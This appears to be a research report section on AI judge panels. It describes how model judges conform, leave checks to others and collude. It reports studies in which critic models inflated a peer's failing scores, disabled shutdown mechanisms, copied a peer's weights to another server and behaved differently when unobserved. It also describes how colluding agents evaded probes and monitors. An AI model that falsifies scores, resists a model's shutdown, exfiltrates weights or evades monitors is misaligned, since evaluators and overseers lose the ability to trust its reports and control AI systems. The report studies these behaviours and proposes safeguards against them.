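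To check that the anchors were not just a flexible way of fitting past data, the researchers estimated them from some runs and used them to predict others. The hidden-anchor model explained 44% of the variation in how Llama's beliefs changed, compared with about 5% for simpler theories. For Qwen, it did no better on average than the simpler theories, and for gpt-oss it did much worse. The evidence for hidden anchors therefore comes mainly from one language model and ten medical cases. A language model that grew more confident each time it reread the symptoms would produce the same pattern, so the apparent anchor may be an effect of rereading.

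A judge with a strong anchor would resist correction as well as conformity. Llama ended on the right diagnosis in 43% of runs, compared with 57% for each of the other two models.

### Leaving the checks to others

Judges might also yield to one another before anyone has expressed a view, by assuming that somebody else will do the checking. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied it in AI agents that worked together on software and consulting projects. Those agents divided up the work, unlike a panel in which every judge evaluates the whole item.

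In one project, a manager and eight coders, all copies of the same Claude model, wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a target for catching cases and a limit on costs, but no program could meet both. The share of sepsis cases caught by the teams' programs was lower than that of programs written by a single agent, by 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6. For two less capable models, the gap was 5 points or less. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. In a second project, to build a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

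Agents in the sepsis teams were less likely to test the finished program on patient data, to notice that it missed cases, and to fix the problem when they noticed it. Across the five models, the single agent's advantage was 24 points but shrank to 4 once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. The model that labelled the behaviours had access to the outcome of each run, which may have strengthened the connection between behaviours and results. That connection was weaker in the news project.

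Having agents review one another's work or talk in a group chat did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to write down the safety requirements and also appoint one agent as safety lead, with responsibility for the whole system and permission to change any agent's work.

A judge on a panel has less opportunity to leave work to others, since it must return its own verdict. It could still skip checking a quotation or a calculation if it expects another judge to check it. An evaluator can test for this by comparing how many checks judges make alone and on a panel. If judges make fewer on a panel, the evaluator can make one judge responsible for verifying the facts before the others discuss them.

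## Collusion: when judges coordinate against the purpose of the evaluation

Judges collude when they coordinate, with one another or with the model they are judging, for some purpose other than accurate evaluation. For example, two judges might pass each other's answers, or keep a favoured model above a pass mark. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) takes its definition from economics, where collusion is a coordinated departure from the rules that benefits the participants and harms someone else. It can be explicit, like a secret agreement, or tacit, as when rival firms keep prices high by watching each other, without discussing it.

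Correlated errors and conformity can produce the same scores without any shared aim. If three judges pass a weak essay, they may all have missed the same mistake, two may have given in to the third, or all three may be working to get it passed. An evaluator can start to tell these apart by changing the procedure:

| Cause | What links the judges | If they can't read one another | If nothing depends on the score |
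|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated errors | Similar training, or the same misleading item | The errors remain | The errors remain |
| Conformity | One judge's verdict sways another | The influence stops | The influence remains |
| Collusion | An aim other than accuracy | It may continue | The motive may disappear |

Collusion also removes some of the protection a panel offers. The median of three scores withstands one corrupted judge, but not two that inflate their scores together.

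### What makes collusion possible

To collude, judges need a common goal, a way to recognise or signal to one another, and a low chance of getting caught. Idowu and colleagues list similar conditions for human cartels, which do best when a few members meet repeatedly, can see whether the others keep to the agreement and can punish those who don't. A fixed panel of three models that marks thousands of items together meets at least two of these conditions, because it is small and its members interact repeatedly.

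A discussion channel lets judges coordinate. One can propose a score, see whether the others adopt it, and press any that don't. The goal of colluding would still have to come from elsewhere, and the channel can make collusion easier to detect because the program can store every message.

The other conditions can exist without a channel. A common goal could come from training. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested five models and often found behaviour that looked like concern for other models. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more of it towards models from their own families. The study doesn't establish that concern caused the behaviour, but the researchers warn that such concern could make misaligned agents more likely to cooperate.

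Judges may also recognise a model from their own family by its style, which could contribute to the same-family preference described earlier. But judges may not need to recognise each other to collude. Idowu and colleagues cite simulations in which pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level, although they could not communicate and nobody had programmed them to collude. Collusion is easier still for copies of one model, because they are likely to reach the same plan separately.

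Preventing judges from communicating also works only if they stay isolated. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another during an evaluation (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by the evaluation group METR).

### Critics that kept another model running

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 conference paper by researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, tested whether a model will protect another model from shutdown when nobody has asked it to. The researchers placed each model in a fictional company called OpenBrain. In the grading scenarios, the model critiqued a second model, its peer, and an honest evaluation would lead the company to shut the peer down.

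The supplement to the team's later paper, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, describes these scenarios in detail. In one, the critic marks 20 of the peer's answers to maths, science and factual questions. According to a policy document, the company will shut down any agent that averages below 80%, and the peer's answers deserve less than that. In another, the critic grades the peer's finances from A to C. The peer has lost money, so it should get a C, which means shutdown.

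The critic also has a record of its past dealings with the peer. In the later version, the record covers 47 rounds of games that test trust and cooperation. The trust score is 9.5 out of 10 for a cooperative peer and 2.1 for an uncooperative one.

The conference paper covers eight models: OpenAI's GPT 5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7. All of them protected peers in some way, even peers they recognised as uncooperative. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Gemini 3 Pro invented elaborate technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct, and wrote in its reasoning that this would lift the peer above the threshold. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead refused openly and argued that the peer deserved an appeal.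 An open refusal is much less dangerous on a panel than a false score, because the evaluator can see that a verdict is missing.

Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a friendly peer in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights, the file that contains the model, to another server in up to 97%. These are the most striking rates, but they don't measure how often a critic raised a score.

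To measure score inflation, the researchers compare the scenario with a baseline that mentions no shutdown policy. If a critic passed a failing peer in 30% of runs with the policy and 10% without it, they would count an effect of 20 percentage points. A critic that grades generously with or without the policy would inflate scores equally often in both, so the subtraction would show no effect.

#### When the critic believes nobody is watching

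In another scenario, the critic must grade the peer and, if the peer fails, shut it down itself. The prompt describes either a process the company does not monitor or one in which the company reviews the critic's decisions. Kahn reports that some critics appeared to grade accurately when they believed humans were watching, but altered scores or secretly saved the peer's weights when they believed they were unobserved.

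However, the monitored critic is also told that the company will retrain or replace evaluators that don't follow policy. It might behave better because of that threat, or because the warning makes the rule more prominent, rather than because it is monitored. Also, the main measure for this scenario is how often the critic fails to carry out the shutdown, not how often it inflates the score.

#### How well the results hold up

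*Peer preservation in LLMs* reports a replication on five of the eight models, with 50 runs per condition. In most scenarios, critics again favoured their peers, and favoured cooperative ones more. The size of the effect was less stable. The rates for GPT 5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results when it reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same setup, possibly because Google had changed the version it serves.

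Another experiment suggests that the behaviour is not universal. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang gave GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3 decisions about shutdown and found three patterns: overriding the instruction, refusing on principle, and complying fully.

A critic that protects a peer is not necessarily colluding in the strict sense, because the peer does nothing in these scenarios and may never learn of the favour. If two critics on a panel inflated the same score for the same reason, but neither took account of the other, they would share a bias. They would be colluding if they coordinated, for instance by agreeing on a believable score. The experiments tested single critics, so they show that a motive for collusion can arise but not that panels act on it.

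### From staged scenarios to ordinary grading

Anthropic researchers ask whether a staged failure like this could plausibly arise in real use, and whether the model would behave the same way outside a test. Most grading is quite unlike the OpenBrain scenarios. A judge usually reads an unsigned answer and a rubric, with no history of dealings with the author and no mention of the consequences of a low mark. The scenarios are closer to workplaces where one AI agent supervises another over a long period and can read company files.

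In the peer-preservation tests, a model may treat the fictional company and the record of trust games as a story in which loyal partners save each other. The instructions also encourage independent action by telling the model to plan carefully and continue without asking for permission. Google DeepMind researchers reported in March 2026 that earlier cases of models resisting shutdown came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of the assigned goal, and that the behaviour almost vanished without such language. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no language of that kind.

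Song's team doesn't know what causes the behaviour. Their possible explanations are role-play, imitation of patterns in the training data, an overgeneralised idea of harm, and a real motive to preserve other models. In the replication, researchers replaced the peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, and four models protected the human about as much as the AI. This fits a reluctance to cause serious harm better than a special loyalty among AI systems.

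The later paper's controls address other explanations. The team replaced OpenBrain with the names of real AI companies, replaced the trust games with casual conversations, removed the instructions that encourage independence, and used peers from other model families. If a critic inflated scores only for models from its own family, for example, favoritism toward that family would be a more plausible explanation than general leniency.

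An inflated score misleads the evaluator whatever the judge's motive. To address this, the evaluator can leave the author's identity and the consequences of a low mark out of the judge's prompt. If the judge needs files that reveal this information, the evaluator can have the judge mark the same answers with and without the shutdown rule and compare the scores.

### Do opposed rewards prevent collusion?

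Debate between opposing models has a built-in defence against collusion. If the winner receives 1 point and the loser −1, two evenly matched debaters, Alice and Bob, each expect 0 on average. Any deal that raises Alice's expected reward to 0.2 lowers Bob's to −0.2, so Bob does better by exposing any false claim she makes. Firms in a cartel, by contrast, can all gain at their customers' expense.

Meeting repeatedly could help debaters collude if both want something outside the game. Repetition helps a cartel because each firm can punish a rival that cuts its price. Debaters with strictly opposed rewards have no joint gain to protect in this way. If Alice and Bob took turns losing, each would still average 0, the same as in an honest contest. But since taking turns wouldn't lower their average reward, even a slight shared preference, such as for getting a particular false answer accepted, could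 give them a reason to do it. Repetition would then let each check that the other was keeping to the deal.

Both debaters are often copies of one model, which raises a different problem. A model that cared about its copies' joint success might not mind which copy won. Training still favors winning, though, because each debate reinforces the winner's moves and discourages the loser's. Programs that learn Go by playing themselves do not learn to lose on purpose. But training could fail to stop existing collusion if neither copy ever tried to expose the other, because there would be no successful exposure to reinforce.

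Two different models with similar training may also share a preference or predict the same moves from each other, which makes tacit coordination easier. Idowu and colleagues recommend mixing models from different providers for this reason, and cite research on AI pricing in which more varied agents colluded less.

In the maths experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the critic was overly hostile to the solver even though it was a copy of it, which gives some support to opposed rewards. But the model had no known reason to collude, so the experiment did not test whether opposed rewards can overcome a shared goal.

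A deliberating panel mostly lacks this defence because its members do not compete. A designer could even give judges a reason to collude by rewarding them for agreeing with the panel. They could then all gain by settling on a safe middle score, regardless of the essay's quality.

### Safeguards borrowed from human institutions

Idowu and colleagues review how regulators, auction designers and public agencies fight collusion, and suggest equivalents for AI systems. They did not test these proposals on panels of judges.

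A cartel agreement is hard to enforce in a sealed-bid auction because a member can undercut its partners before they find out. Having judges score privately before they deliberate has a similar effect. The evaluator can also keep the people who tune the judges from setting the rules that trigger an investigation, much as companies separate auditors from the staff they audit. Separating the judges completely would end deliberation and lose any corrections it produces, so it makes sense to let them deliberate but record their private scores and compare them with the later ones.

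**Rotation.** Agencies rotate inspectors to keep them from growing too close to the firms they oversee. An evaluator can likewise draw a new random panel for each item and hide the judges' names. Suppose 3 of 12 available judges would collude. A random panel of three contains at least two of them about 13% of the time, whereas a fixed panel might contain them every time. Rotation does little if the 12 judges are versions of one model with the same goal. Judges also shouldn't choose which items they mark. *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) simulated peer review and found that letting reviewers bid for papers removed the protection against collusion that random assignment gave.

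Some audits should follow a warning sign and others should be random, so that judges can't predict them. If a human re-marks a random 5% of items and a panel has inflated 20 scores, the chance of checking at least one of them is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. But one inflated score may look like ordinary leniency, so the auditor needs to look for a pattern. Idowu and colleagues suggest replaying an exchange with some or all of the communication removed. *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing groups of AI agents, examines what the agents do as well as what they write. On a panel, the auditor could check whether two judges mark a certain model higher when they serve together than when they serve apart. This compares each pair with itself, which matters because judges with similar training will often agree without coordinating.

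**Rewards for reporting.** Competition authorities often grant immunity to the first cartel member to confess. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a price-fixing cartel to the European Commission, which fined other members a total of €2.93 billion. The AI equivalent would reward a judge for exposing another judge's collusion. A judge could then file false reports, or two judges could take turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards. Each report therefore needs evidence that a human can check. A judge may also have learned to collude without internally representing that it is doing so, in which case it would have nothing to report.

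Immunity is attractive to a cartel member only because the alternative is a large fine. It's unclear what threat would have the same effect on an AI judge. An evaluator can remove the judge from the panel, but its developer can release a slightly altered copy under a new name. A penalty during training is more direct. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation in which penalising programs for charging more than the market average brought collusion close to zero. That penalty relied on a visible market price, and an essay has no comparable reference score unless a human marks it.

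### Why collusion detectors look better than they are

An evaluator could also try to detect collusion with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing text). Earlier probes appeared to separate colluding groups from honest ones almost perfectly. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, November 2026) shows that much of this success came from how researchers had tested the probes.

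One study ran 2,500 committee discussions in which three to eight copies of Qwen3-14B talked for four rounds, then voted between an option that the evidence supported and one that it didn't. In 1,000 of the discussions, one or more agents were secretly instructed to push the unsupported option. When two or more agents received this instruction, they could also confer privately. In 41% of these 1,000 discussions, all the instructed agents voted for the unsupported option.

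In one example, a committee had to decide whether to fix security flaws in voting software before an election. Two members privately agreed to play down the risk. One of them said publicly that the flaws were hard to exploit in practice, which sounded like an independent technical opinion and would not by itself prove collusion.

Mohsin and Rahman measure detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen colluding case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They found three ways tests inflate AUROC.

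#### Scoring after the vote

If a test counts only successful collusion and scores detection after the vote, a detector can identify collusion from the outcome alone. A rule that flagged any discussion with a vote for the unsupported option scored 0.990, but it cannot be used before the vote. When language models judging the transcripts had to decide before the vote, their scores fell from 0.97 to 0.67.

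#### Detecting the instruction

In earlier tests, only the colluders were instructed to collude, so a detector could succeed by detecting the instruction, whether or not the agent followed it. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction along with a note saying the agent had decided to refuse. The published probe could not tell these agents from colluders (0.46). Their reconstruction of a second published detector, AcMAS, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

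They then trained a stronger probe with refusers among its honest examples. This one separated the two groups perfectly, until they removed the instruction and the private messages from the text that the model processed:

| Probe | Colluders and refusers, full text | The same, instruction and private messages removed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with refusers as honest examples | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Trained on agents that chose freely whether to join | 0.93 | 0.73 |

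The probe in the second row learned from agents that had all received the same prompt, so it had to rely on something related to their choice. Its better result without the instruction suggests that the activations contain some trace of the decision. The removal test is imperfect because it also gives both probes a kind of input they had not seen in training.

#### Comparing a probe with a reader that has no evidence

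Researchers often show that probes beat monitors that only read the conversation. But in 57% of the collusion attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the unsupported option before the vote, so a monitor reading the conversation had little to detect. Even a classifier given every member's public position in every round caught only 5% of attempts when limited to false alarms in 1% of innocent discussions. The stronger probe caught 86%, mostly because it could detect an instruction that the conversation monitor was not shown. The attempts with no public argument usually failed, and they made up only 19% of the successful ones.

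#### What a detector can still do

Detecting an instruction is useful when the evaluator can't see it, such as when an attacker has hidden it in a judge's input. Probes may also detect a goal that comes from training. When Mohsin and Rahman trained the collusive goal into some agents and left it out of every prompt, the stronger probe still separated them from honest agents (0.995). But at the alarm threshold from the earlier tests, it also flagged 21% to 28% of honest discussions.

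Detecting the decision to collude remains difficult. With false alarms limited to 1%, the best probe trained on free choices detected 45% of attempts. If 100 of 10,000 panels colluded, it would detect 45 of them and wrongly flag 99 honest ones. When the researchers told all the agents that a monitor was watching and told the colluders to evade it, the stronger probe's detection rate fell from 87% to 55%. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss.

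These tests used fairly small open models, and nearly all the collusion came from instructions or from training on the replies of instructed agents. Mohsin and Rahman also tried their probe, without retraining it, on another team's recordings of agents that had begun to collude without being told to. The probe did no better than guessing (0.50), while a classifier that counted words reached 0.89, because those agents had discussed their plans openly in the channel. Probes also need access to a model's activations, which evaluators don't have for commercial models they can only query over the internet. For a panel of such judges, evaluators have to rely on the scores and the transcript.
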